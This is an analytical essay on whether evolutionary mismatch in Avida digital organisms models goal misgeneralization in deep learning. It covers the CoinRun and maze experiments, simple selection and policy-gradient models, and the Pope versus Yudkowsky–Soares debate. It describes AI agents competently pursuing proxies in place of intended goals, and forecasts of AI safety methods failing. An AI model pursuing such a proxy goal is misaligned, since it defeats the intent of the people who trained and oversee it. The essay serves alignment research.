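# Whether evolutionary mismatch in digital organisms is a sound model of goal misgeneralization in deep learning

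## The two failures, and what would make one a sound model of the other

Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources in a simulated world. Biologists use them to study evolution faster and in more detail than they can with living things. The term also covers small neural networks that researchers evolve by copying, mutation and selection. When the organisms' world changes, traits that once helped them survive and reproduce may stop helping, yet the organisms keep them. The resulting loss of fitness is an evolutionary mismatch, a term biologists apply mostly to natural species, especially humans.

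In goal misgeneralization, a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward, but in conditions that differ from those of training, it keeps its skills and applies them to something other than what earned the reward. AI safety researchers worry about this more than about ordinary breakdown because a capable system with the wrong goal can do harm that an incapable one cannot.

Writers on AI risk have long explained goal misgeneralization by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left descendants, and it produced people who care about food and love. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) draws this analogy and traces public discussion of it back to at least 2016. Its example, like most in print, concerns humans. If the comparison also holds for digital organisms, they would be more convenient to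 study, because an experimenter can rerun their evolution, record every mutation and change their world at will. Whether it holds depends on what goes wrong in each case and on what one expects of a model.

### How a digital organism works

Avida is the best-known platform for digital organisms. Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown began building it at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Harnessing Digital Evolution* (McKinley, Cheng and colleagues, 2008). Each program in Avida has its own memory space, which makes experiments easier to control than in Thomas Ray's earlier system, Tierra, where all programs shared one. The International Society for Artificial Life lists dozens of studies that have used Avida, on subjects from parasites to altruism.

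The most fully documented experiment is in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003). Each organism has a genome, a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and a virtual processor that executes them in turn. Each instruction does something small, such as moving a number, comparing two numbers, jumping to another place in the loop, or copying one instruction into the offspring. Any random change to a genome still leaves a program that runs, though usually no better than before and often worse.

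Lenski and colleagues wrote the ancestor by hand. It had 50 instructions, 15 for copying itself and 35 blanks, and could do nothing but reproduce. During copying, each instruction had a 0.0025 chance of changing into a different one, and each copied genome had a 0.05 chance of losing an instruction and the same chance of gaining one. The ancestor therefore averaged 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations per birth. The world was a grid of 3,600 cells, each with room for one organism. A newborn replaced whatever was in its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, so a lineage that copied itself faster than its neighbours tended to displace them.

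Selection for anything beyond fast copying came from processor time. Executing an instruction costs one unit of energy, and an organism that receives more energy than its neighbours runs, and therefore reproduces, faster. An organism could multiply its share by reading in strings of 32 bits, performing a logic operation on them and putting out an answer that was correct in every bit. Nine operations earned such a bonus. The easiest, NOT and NAND, doubled the organism's energy; the hardest, EQU, which marks the positions at which two strings agree, multiplied it by 32. Each operation counted once in a lifetime, and the bonuses compounded, so that an organism performing both NOT and EQU gained a factor of 64. Fitness was then

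fitness = (genome length ÷ energy spent per life cycle) × (product of the bonuses earned).

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations during the experiment, which lasted about 15,900 of the ancestor's generations. It never evolved in another 50 populations where only EQU earned a bonus. The simpler operations had supplied the parts for EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues followed most closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do it, although a single mutation had completed the set.

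The list of bonuses is part of the environment, and nothing in the genome refers to it. An organism that computes EQU has instructions that output the right string because ancestors with those instructions reproduced faster. These organisms also learned nothing that they could pass on. The genome specified the behaviour itself, which is called direct encoding.

McKinley and colleagues argue that Avida "does not simulate evolution—it is an instance of evolution", because it meets the three conditions for evolution, which are replication, variation and differences in fitness. If they are right, an argument about natural selection applies to Avida directly, rather than by analogy, provided the argument relies only on those three conditions and not also on brains, childhoods or culture.

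### Evolutionary mismatch and adaptation executors

Evolutionary mismatch is a loss of fitness that occurs because a trait shaped by past conditions persists in changed ones. The standard example is the human taste for rich food. LessWrong's *adaptation executors*, a short reference entry on a site where much of the early debate about AI alignment took place, argues that if taste buds served fitness itself, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious. They do not, because taste buds evolved when calories were scarce.

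An adaptation executor is an organism that acts on inherited traits that raised fitness in the past, rather than seeking fitness itself. The distinction comes from evolutionary psychology and is best known from Tooby and Cosmides (1992), *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. They argue that selection works on designs over many generations, while an individual's actions at any moment depend only on the mechanisms it has inherited and the input they receive. Their example is a woman who salts her eggs. To explain her behavior, one should ask what mechanism for liking salt she inherited, if any, and how that mechanism fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, not how the salt increases her fitness.

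Tooby and Cosmides were writing about people, but they also hold that the logic of Darwinism would apply equally to self-reproducing robots, or to anything else that reproduces with heritable variation. Their argument can therefore extend to digital organisms. The extension is easy to accept, because few people would think that a loop of 83 instructions, the length of the genome that ended up most common in the population Lenski and colleagues followed, is trying to have descendants.

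An adaptation executor may still have goals. Tooby and Cosmides think that some evolved mechanisms work by seeking immediate goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They deny that any of these mechanisms represents fitness as its goal, and they doubt that any computational system could. They name Richard Alexander and Paul Turke as biologists who see the matter somewhat differently. The term therefore covers both a blind reflex and a flexible, resourceful search for food. This breadth complicates the comparison with goal misgeneralization, because only the resourceful kind resembles an agent that pursues something.

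Symons (1990) cautions in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its design and why it spread, which a count of present offspring does not establish. Poor reproduction in a new environment is therefore not enough to show a mismatch, because the new environment may be harsher for every design, or the organism may have had bad luck. One also has to show that the trait spread because of an advantage it gave under the old conditions, and that its persistence now causes the poor reproduction.

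For human traits this is laborious and often disputed. In Avida an experimenter can compute it, and Lenski and colleagues made a similar calculation. They examined the 23 mutations that had first produced EQU and found that 20 of them would have lowered fitness if EQU had carried no bonus, since most destroyed some other function and many slowed copying. If the bonus for EQU is withdrawn, an organism with one of those 20 mutations will still compute EQU, because its genome has not changed, and will do worse than its parent would have done. Lenski and colleagues made the calculation to weigh the side effects of a new function, not to study changing environments, but it describes a small, fully traceable mismatch.

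In a second case, McKinley and colleagues rewarded organisms for spreading the largest number that any cell in the grid contained. The genome that came to dominate one population did not reproduce until it had received a message carrying a number larger than its own. This does little harm among neighbours that send such messages, but alone on an empty grid the same organism would never reproduce. Both cases count as mismatch because the definition requires only a loss of fitness, whether or not the organism still does anything skilful. The organism computing EQU still performs a difficult task that is no longer rewarded, while the isolated organism only waits for a message.

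Mismatch also depends on how fast conditions change. McKinley and colleagues describe populations whose only useful resource, an equivalent of sunlight, was available for less of each simulated day as the years went by. Selection kept pace with this change, and the organisms evolved to sleep through the dark hours and, in most populations, to wake shortly before the resource came back. Mismatch appears when conditions change faster than selection can follow, and it lasts until selection catches up. A neural network has no comparable way to catch up once its makers have stopped training it.

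### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in deep learning in experiments. They used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses actions and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. The algorithm uses a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights of one network in the direction that most reduces an error.

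Their main experiment used CoinRun, an arcade game whose levels are generated by a program, so a player cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and in all of them the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. The experimenters then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach and had it play without further training.

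The agent ran to the right-hand end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as well as before, and generally went straight past the coin. The behaviour recurred across training runs with different random starting points. Throughout training, running right had earned exactly as much reward as fetching the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. Running right was a proxy, meaning something that went with reward in training but need not do so later.

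Next they varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. A level whose coin is not at the far end is a distinguishing situation, because pursuing the proxy and pursuing the rewarded goal earn different amounts there. When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and larger shares increased this further.

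Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into the coin by chance if the coin were invisible. Even the agents that had never encountered a displaced coin in training missed it somewhat less often than this estimate implies, so the coin had a weak influence on their behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues ran another test to establish what the agent had learned to pursue instead. In training, the coin was at the end wall and the agent reached both by moving right, so it might have been heading for the wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right" over "go to the wall". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which still uses the experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization, describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That is a fair enough summary, although an agent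 pursuing that location would have stopped there.

The permeable wall also showed that two parts of the network had learned different things. These parts, built on shared layers, were an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent had gone through. In a comparison of 950 images from various stages of a level, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, whereas nearness to the end raised it a great deal. The actor had thus learned to move right under the guidance of a critic whose estimate peaked at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the result a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". A single training process may therefore instil more than one proxy.

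In one of three further experiments, all set in mazes, an agent was trained to find cheese that always lay in the top right-hand corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random spots within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels made a large difference. The coin could be anywhere in those few levels, while the cheese moved often but not far. How strongly a situation separates proxy from goal may therefore matter as much as how often it comes up.

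In the colour-or-shape maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so that location could not serve as a cue. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases in which the red line lay on the way to the gem). The training reward does not determine which choice was correct, since neither object is a yellow line. As the paper notes, choosing the gem is a misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. The experiment measures which of two equally good cues, colour or shape, the network had come to rely on.

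In the last of the mazes, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent collected every key before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the human taste for calories, because in both cases something scarce and useful became plentiful and the behaviour that gathers it continued.

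### What counts as goal misgeneralization

In slides that accompanied the paper, Langosco and colleagues also changed the contrast of the CoinRun image, which corrupted the agent's view of the level. They class the result as a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization, because the agent no longer does anything competently. The definition of goal misgeneralization excludes such cases by requiring both that reward in the test is low and that a goal explains the agent's behaviour better than a fixed routine does.

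To make the second requirement exact, the paper compares two families of explanation for the path τ that an agent takes. One family consists of "agents", each of which pursues some reward function. The other consists of "devices", each of which is a fixed rule from observations to actions. Each family assigns a probability to τ, averaged over its members according to how plausible each was beforehand. Call these averages p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and

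p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

holds on average over the paths it takes in the new environment. Langosco and colleagues computed the two quantities only for a small grid world, and they are frank about the limits of the method. It is hard to say which goals are plausible beforehand, the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and systems with many agents do not fit the scheme naturally. That last limit touches digital organisms, which live in crowds and sometimes, as with the organism that waits for messages, depend on them.

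This definition concerns behaviour and does not require the network to represent a goal or to plan. Much of the earlier discussion, including the work that introduced the evolutionary analogy, concerned a more specific possibility, mesa-optimization, in which training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can happen without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They also distinguish goal misgeneralization from the exploitation of a badly written reward. A system that exploits such a reward scores well on it, while an agent that misgeneralizes scores badly even if the reward is flawless.

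The paper gives two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills; otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions and fails when conditions change. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues stress that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Both are easy to meet, since almost any realistic task needs varied training and contains many proxies. Most of the explanation must therefore lie in the biases of the network and the training algorithm, which make some proxies easier to learn than the real goal. Langosco and colleagues expect the favoured proxies to rest on simpler features than the goal, or to be denser, giving feedback more often. They use evolution as an example, with "eat rich food" as a denser and simpler proxy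 for "maximize fitness".

To apply the definition to Avida, we have to decide what corresponds to reward. Selection in Avida favours reproduction, and performing the logic operation EQU helps an organism reproduce only while the environment gives a bonus for it. So leaving descendants corresponds to getting the coin and EQU corresponds to running right, although the bonuses make logic operations look like the natural candidate for reward. On this reading, an experimenter who withdraws a bonus changes the environment so that an old route to success no longer works, but keeps the same standard of success, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. Low fitness then corresponds to low reward. It is much less clear whether anything in an Avida organism meets the other requirement, behaviour that a goal explains better than a routine.

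### Four things that "sound model" can mean

Calling mismatch in digital organisms a sound model of goal misgeneralization could mean any of four things: that it illustrates the failure, proves such a failure can occur, identifies the cause, or predicts when the failure will occur and which proxies a network will learn. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true even if the next is false.

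An illustration needs only a documented case in which a process selects for one thing but gets another that used to accompany it, and a later change separates the two. The organism that keeps computing EQU after the bonus is gone would qualify. The two failures need not share a mechanism. An illustration is a poor one, however, if it would lead a newcomer to infer something false, for instance that a trained network is as rigid as a short loop of instructions, or that mutation and gradient descent find improvements in the same way.

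A single case is enough to prove that goal misgeneralization is possible, but a digital organism counts as a case only if it keeps its skills and directs them at the wrong thing. Losing fitness is not enough. An evolved program that competently pursues a proxy shows that evolved programs can do so, and extending the conclusion to networks trained by gradient descent requires an argument that the difference between the two processes doesn't matter. That argument mattered more before 2022, when there was no experimental example from deep learning. The CoinRun agent is such an example, and it establishes the possibility without relying on biology. A clear digital case could still provide evidence that the failure is not limited to one family of algorithms.

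The claim about causes has a weak and a strong version. On the weak version, both failures happen because the past contained too few situations that distinguished the goal from the proxy, so nothing favoured the goal. This may well be true, but it does little more than restate the second precondition of Langosco and colleagues, and it would hold for nearly any system that people train or select by results. On the strong version, selection and gradient descent also share a bias toward the same sorts of proxy, such as simple or dense ones, which would be a real discovery.

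Either version calls for interventions, in which an experimenter changes the suspected cause and watches whether the failure grows or shrinks. Adding distinguishing levels to CoinRun at a rate of 2% was one such intervention. An experimenter could also change the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a proof that goal misgeneralization can arise when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward. Avida is, if anything, better suited to such work. When Lenski and colleagues suspected that a harmful mutation had helped EQU evolve, they reversed it in the first genome that could perform EQU, and the ability disappeared. To support a common cause, someone would have to make the same change in both kinds of system and find the same response, because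 two failures that look alike could have quite different origins.

A predictive model would let someone who knows digital organisms well say in advance whether a given network will misgeneralize and which proxy it will have learned, and be right more often than someone who reasoned from the network alone. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives an example of what the evidence might look like. Brown and Young trained agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, using more than 100 different training histories, and recorded what each agent chose when it faced 276 different pairs of objects. They then built a compact mathematical model that predicts the choices from the history. Their agents generalized more by shape than by colour, the reverse of the result in the 2022 maze. The two results don't contradict each other, because the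 studies used different objects and mazes. Still, they show that image-reading networks in two simple mazes can favour different features, and in CoinRun the actor and the critic of a single network learned different proxies. Predictions drawn from evolved programs would have to get such details right or be limited to coarser questions, such as whether a proxy will prevail over the intended goal at all.

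## The case that both failures have one cause

Natural selection and gradient descent both favor systems for how they behave in a limited range of situations. Two systems that behave alike in all of those situations do equally well, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. Those who see one cause behind evolutionary mismatch and goal misgeneralization argue that any process of this kind leaves open what the resulting systems will pursue outside that range.

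### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", uses food as its main example. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a taste for sweet and fatty things led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos and Doritos. The small gap between what people pursued and what helped them reproduce became large once technology offered new options. He expects something similar of AI systems and thinks their helpfulness today probably won't carry over to the future. Lawfare's account of the book quotes the prediction that training an AI to be nice will produce "an alien mechanical mind".

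In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares describe natural selection and gradient descent as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". They also list large differences between the two and warn against loose analogies between AI and biology. They think that if evolution ran again from roughly the jellyfish stage, it would almost certainly not produce human values, and they don't expect gradient descent to produce them either. So they do not predict that AI systems will want what humans want. Their argument depends only on the similarity that both processes optimize outward behaviour in the conditions at hand.

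In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, a pessimist named Doomimir makes the same argument to an optimist named Simplicia. He says that the concept of fitness appears nowhere in human motivation. Parental love once tracked fitness closely but now tracks it less well, because industrial society gives parents ways to benefit their children that don't spread their genes. If people could one day move their minds onto computers, parental love would stop tracking fitness altogether, since they would have no reason to keep their DNA. Doomimir takes this to refute what he calls the "naïve mirroring expectation", the belief that training on a reward produces a system that pursues that reward. Simplicia also rejects that belief, but she disagrees with him about whether designers can predict what training will produce and plan for it.

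Doomimir also offers two cases from artificial selection. When experimenters selected insects for small subpopulations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive chickens that made their neighbours less productive. These are poor examples of a shared cause, because nothing changed between selection and failure. The breeders got what they selected for, but their criterion was bad. That is closer to exploiting a badly written reward, which Langosco and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

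Langosco and colleagues also make a version of the argument without biology. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer what reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. If two reward functions favour the same actions in every observed situation, more observation of the same kind will not separate them. Training a network involves a similar ambiguity. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so the agent's rewards fitted "get the coin" and "run right" equally well.

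None of these writers discusses digital organisms, but the argument applies to them with little adjustment. In Avida, one organism might always compute the logic operation EQU, while another computes it only as long as the environment gives a bonus for it. While the bonus lasts, both organisms collect it, so selection does not favor the one that would stop computing EQU when the bonus ended.

### One calculation for both processes

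A simple model makes the claim exact. Suppose there are two rules of behaviour, one that pursues the rewarded goal and one that pursues the proxy. Their average payoffs in training are W_goal and W_proxy, and the difference between them is

D = W_goal − W_proxy.

Take selection first. A share p of the population follows the goal rule, and the rest, 1 − p, follow the proxy. Offspring inherit their parent's rule, and each organism leaves offspring in proportion to its payoff. The average payoff is W = p × W_goal + (1 − p) × W_proxy, so the share of the next generation that follows the goal rule is p × W_goal ÷ W. Subtracting p gives

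change in p = p(1 − p) × D ÷ W.

Now take a single agent that follows the goal rule with probability p and the proxy otherwise. Reinforcement learning often uses a policy gradient, which means that it works out how average reward would change with each adjustable number in the agent and moves those numbers accordingly. Let the adjustable number here be the log-odds of the goal rule, θ = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The agent's average reward is again W, and p rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p), so

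slope of W with respect to θ = p(1 − p) × D.

The product p(1 − p) × D appears in both results. Selection applies it to the share p, while the policy gradient applies it to the log-odds, so the two processes move at different speeds. They still move in the same direction and stop under the same conditions. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman makes a similar but broader claim that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness.

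If no situation in training distinguishes the two rules, then D = 0, and both expressions are zero for any value of p. Training then pushes the system toward neither the goal nor the proxy, however many generations or training steps it runs, though p can still shift by chance.

Suppose next that a fraction q of training situations do distinguish the rules, and that in those situations the goal rule earns G more on average. Then D = q × G. In CoinRun the coin is worth 10. If the coin is out of place in 2% of levels, and an agent that runs right always misses it there, then

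D = 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 per level.

An agent that seeks the coin scores 10 per level, and one that runs right scores 9.8. If a population reproduced in proportion to these scores, the odds in favour of the goal rule would grow by a factor of 10 ÷ 9.8 each generation. The rule would spread from 1% of the population to half of it in about 230 generations. If no coins were displaced, it would stay at 1%, apart from chance.

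This agrees with the improvement that Langosco and colleagues found when they displaced 2% of the coins. It also explains why 100,000 varied levels had not been enough without that change. The agent learned to move skilfully because the obstacles and enemies varied, but the coin was always in the same place, so adding more such levels could not help the agent choose between the two rules.

The figure of 0.2 is illustrative, not measured. The true difference is smaller, because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit a displaced coin by accident. A more serious problem is that the model assumes the agent chooses between two ready-made rules. A real network builds its rules during training from largely shared weights, and it may end up with a mixture, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin still had a weak influence on them. The calculation explains why training without situations that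 distinguish the two rules cannot favour the goal, but it can't be used to work out how many displaced coins a given network needs.

The model also leaves out costs, which matter more for digital organisms. Suppose that following the goal rule costs c more per situation than following the proxy, because the system has to check something first. Then

D = q × G − c.

If there are no distinguishing situations, D is now negative, and selection removes the goal rule. The rule spreads only if q is greater than c ÷ G. In Avida, c is greater than zero because every instruction uses energy. An organism that checked whether EQU still earned a bonus would execute more instructions than one that just computed EQU, so it would reproduce a little more slowly in a world where the bonus never changed.

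### How a proxy can earn more than the goal

In the cases so far, the proxy is favored either because nothing selects against it or because it is easier to follow. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) found a further reason in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, where they asked why animals explore and play without immediate benefit. They concluded that a creature that learns may achieve more fitness if its rewards come partly from something other than fitness. Three of them had set out the framework earlier in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*

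The framework keeps fitness and reward apart. Fitness is the score that a whole life earns by the standard of evolution, and the agent need not know it. Reward is the signal from which the agent learns while it is alive. Singh and colleagues define the best reward function, r*, as the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)].

Here h is the history of a life spent learning from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over chance and the environments that the agent might face. Because fitness itself is one of the candidates for r, the best reward function does at least as well as rewarding fitness directly, but we still have to find out whether it does better.

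In one experiment it did much better. A simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps in a small grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only when standing on it. After the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten. The bird learned a model of its world and planned with it, but the model was based on the false assumption that the bird's current observation contained everything relevant to where the worm was.

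Birds rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.09 worms in their lives. Their model led them to expect food where they had found it before, and they got stuck. Birds that received no reward and moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found gave more weight to taking actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place (0.989) than to eating (0.147). Birds with this reward ate 408.7 worms.

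In another experiment, agents lived for 20,000 steps in a world with two boxes, and food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalized hungry agents less when they opened a box, so they spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food arrived, they already knew how to get it. Some other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, and these agents did worse because they didn't take the time to eat.

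Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to the agents' limitations. If the agents lived long enough in a stable world and their learning method was guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, a reward for fitness alone would be enough. They cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants, while anyone with less understanding would do better by valuing eating and sex for their own sake. On this account, the human taste for rich food may have been a better design than a desire for descendants, given how little our ancestors could have known about what leads to descendants.

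This result strengthens the case for a common cause because it gives a reason to expect proxies even when training contains situations that distinguish them from the true goal. Langosco and colleagues cite it when they suggest that agents with limited experience or computing power will often earn more of the true reward if they are trained on a proxy.

Neither Avida nor CoinRun fits the result exactly. An Avida organism learns nothing during its life, so it has no reward function for selection to improve. The CoinRun agent learned from the true reward, and its designers did not search for a better one. The result applies most directly to digital organisms that learn during their lives, and perhaps to networks that keep learning or planning after their makers stop training them. Singh and colleagues compared candidate reward functions by computer search and did not evolve them. Their work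 therefore shows which rewards selection would favour if they arose, but not whether mutation would produce them.

They did not test the birds in a changed world either. If every new worm appeared in the same spot, a bird with a strong taste for novelty would presumably keep leaving the food to explore the other corridors, while a bird that cared only about eating would probably do well. The preference that had multiplied the catch would now reduce it. This would be a mismatch in the full sense, because a skilled agent would be pursuing something other than fitness.

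Avida offers a loose parallel. EQU evolved only where simpler operations also earned bonuses, so rewarding those operations as well produced more EQU than rewarding EQU alone. In the two-rule model, this is because p started at zero. The bonus for EQU was large with or without those other bonuses, but it couldn't help a rule spread while no organism followed it.

### Which proxy wins, and whether the failure is competent

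When D is zero, training gives no reason to prefer either the goal or the proxy. The argument so far therefore shows that the outcome is underdetermined, but not that it will be bad. Doomimir himself gives an example where it would probably be good. Suppose someone searches for the shortest program that does modular arithmetic correctly on all numbers up to a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros). Countless programs are right below that limit and wrong above it, so the training data don't determine which program the search will find. Yet Doomimir expects the preference for short programs to select one that works above the limit too, because the simplest way to get all the tested cases right is to do arithmetic.

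In a network, the biases of the learning algorithm play the same role, and the CoinRun results suggest that they are strong. The same failure came up in run after run, whereas the absence of a signal alone might have left some agents seeking the coin and others running right. Something other than reward was therefore pushing consistently toward the proxy. If running right is easier to learn, an agent will probably learn it first. It then receives the full reward, so no training signal remains to teach it about the coin.

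A common cause at this level therefore doesn't tell us whether evolved programs and trained networks will settle on the same proxies. Supporters and critics of the common-cause view disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the proxy even in the human case. Yudkowsky and Soares think that would have been very hard. In their book, an alien who knew how human taste had evolved might have guessed that people would crave bear fat with honey and salt, but would not have thought of ice cream. Simplicia replies that aliens who studied our ancestors could have foreseen that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. Falk Lieder, commenting in January 2026 on the forum post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, similarly thinks that preferences for ice cream, sucralose and contraception were a predictable result of natural selection under constraints, since each comes from a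 mechanism that evolved to detect progress toward something useful.

Part of this disagreement is about how much detail a prediction needs. The bear fat and the ice cream are both rich in sugar, salt and fat, so the imaginary alien predicted the right proxy but not the product. That would be a success for someone who wants to know which kinds of proxy a process favours, but it might not be precise enough for someone who has to decide whether a powerful AI is safe.

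Agents can also learn a proxy when training gives some signal in favour of the goal. Some agents in the cheese maze kept heading for the corner although this was already an imperfect strategy during training, and the agents that hoarded keys had also learned a proxy that did not match the reward perfectly. In the two-rule model, any positive D should eventually eliminate the proxy. The proxy may have persisted because D was too small to matter in the time available, or because the networks were not choosing between two separate rules. Either way, the claim that "nothing in training favoured the goal" is false in these cases, and a common cause would have to include the reasons why some proxies survive weak pressure.

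The model also assumes competence, since both of its rules are for an agent that can already run, jump and avoid enemies. We can expect training to produce such skills, because an agent that cannot jump does badly on most levels whichever rule it follows, so training rewards jumping almost everywhere. Yudkowsky has argued more generally that a false belief gets corrected whenever it leads to a wrong prediction, but nothing corrects a goal that happens to agree with the training objective in every case that comes up.

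But the same calculation applies to skills outside the range of training. Suppose an agent could recognize obstacles in either of two ways, one that works at any image contrast and one that works only at the contrast used in training. Both earn the same reward in training, so D is zero, and nothing favours the reliable one. If the contrast changes, an agent using the fragile method will run into obstacles, which is a capability failure. Underdetermination predicts both kinds of breakdown, so it cannot by itself explain why an agent would lose its goal but keep its skills.

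Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may arise from training environments diverse enough to make skills robust. Yudkowsky and Soares add that training for success tends to produce something like wanting, because systems that persist toward an outcome succeed more often. Both ideas are plausible for a network that has to get past new obstacles on every level, but less so for an Avida organism, which can do very well by running much the same instructions in every life.

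## The case against the comparison, and the case for a limited use of it

The argument for a common cause omits the details of brains, genomes and generations by design. Critics reply that these details fully explain how human behavior came to depart from what maximizes fitness, so the human case gives no reason to expect the same of AI.

### Pope's argument from mechanism

Quintin Pope (2023) makes this criticism step by step in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become generally capable while the methods that kept them safe stop working. Proponents, including Nate Soares, point to human history. Evolution took a very long time to produce the human brain. Humans then transformed the world very quickly by evolutionary standards, without adopting fitness as their goal.

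Pope starts with an ordinary animal species. Each generation learns throughout its life but passes on only its genes, and selection changes the mix of genes slightly. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. Almost all the learning therefore happens within lifetimes and is lost when the animals die.

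Humans got around this because culture lets each generation pass on some of what it has learned. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, the sudden rise of humans came from removing one bottleneck. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into training a single large model, and they keep the result.

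Pope thinks the same arrangement explains why humans departed from fitness. A brain learns from its own reward signals and prediction errors, none of which refers to fitness, and evolution cannot correct what a person learns when it does nothing for reproduction. A modern person's brain also learns in the modern environment, not the ancestral one. A child comes to love ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. Pope therefore calls ancestral and modern humans different "training runs". Nobody would call it misgeneralization if two networks trained on different data behaved differently. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, was a single trained network that faced new levels without further training.

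Some mismatch remains under this redescription, because the genes that build the human reward system spread in one environment and now operate in another, where they lead people to learn different things. Pope can accept this, since his main point is that nobody builds AI that way. To repeat what happened to humans, he argues, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose training signal leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He considers this a terrible idea even for a developer who cares only about capability. One method for teaching networks to learn quickly used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

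Pope therefore concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human outcome, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. His argument concerns animals that learn, so it may not apply to Avida organisms, which learn nothing during their lives.

### EVO-Inc. and the dispute over evidence

To defend the rule, Pope imagines people trying to build reliable cars. None of their prototypes has burst into flames, but someone warns that more powerful versions will, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. An investigation finds that EVO-Inc.'s cars exploded because the insane space clowns who ran the company had fitted armed landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing from those explosions. They might try to apply the lesson by putting armour between the driver and the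 wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in a long reply that if a company that used landmines as hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, that would be valuable information about whether to trust companies to avoid obvious dangers. He also thinks Pope's rule would exclude most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism rarely carries over exactly. Finally, he argues that if civilization had developed slowly over millions of years and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness, it would seem crazy not to become more optimistic about AI, so what did happen must count as evidence too.

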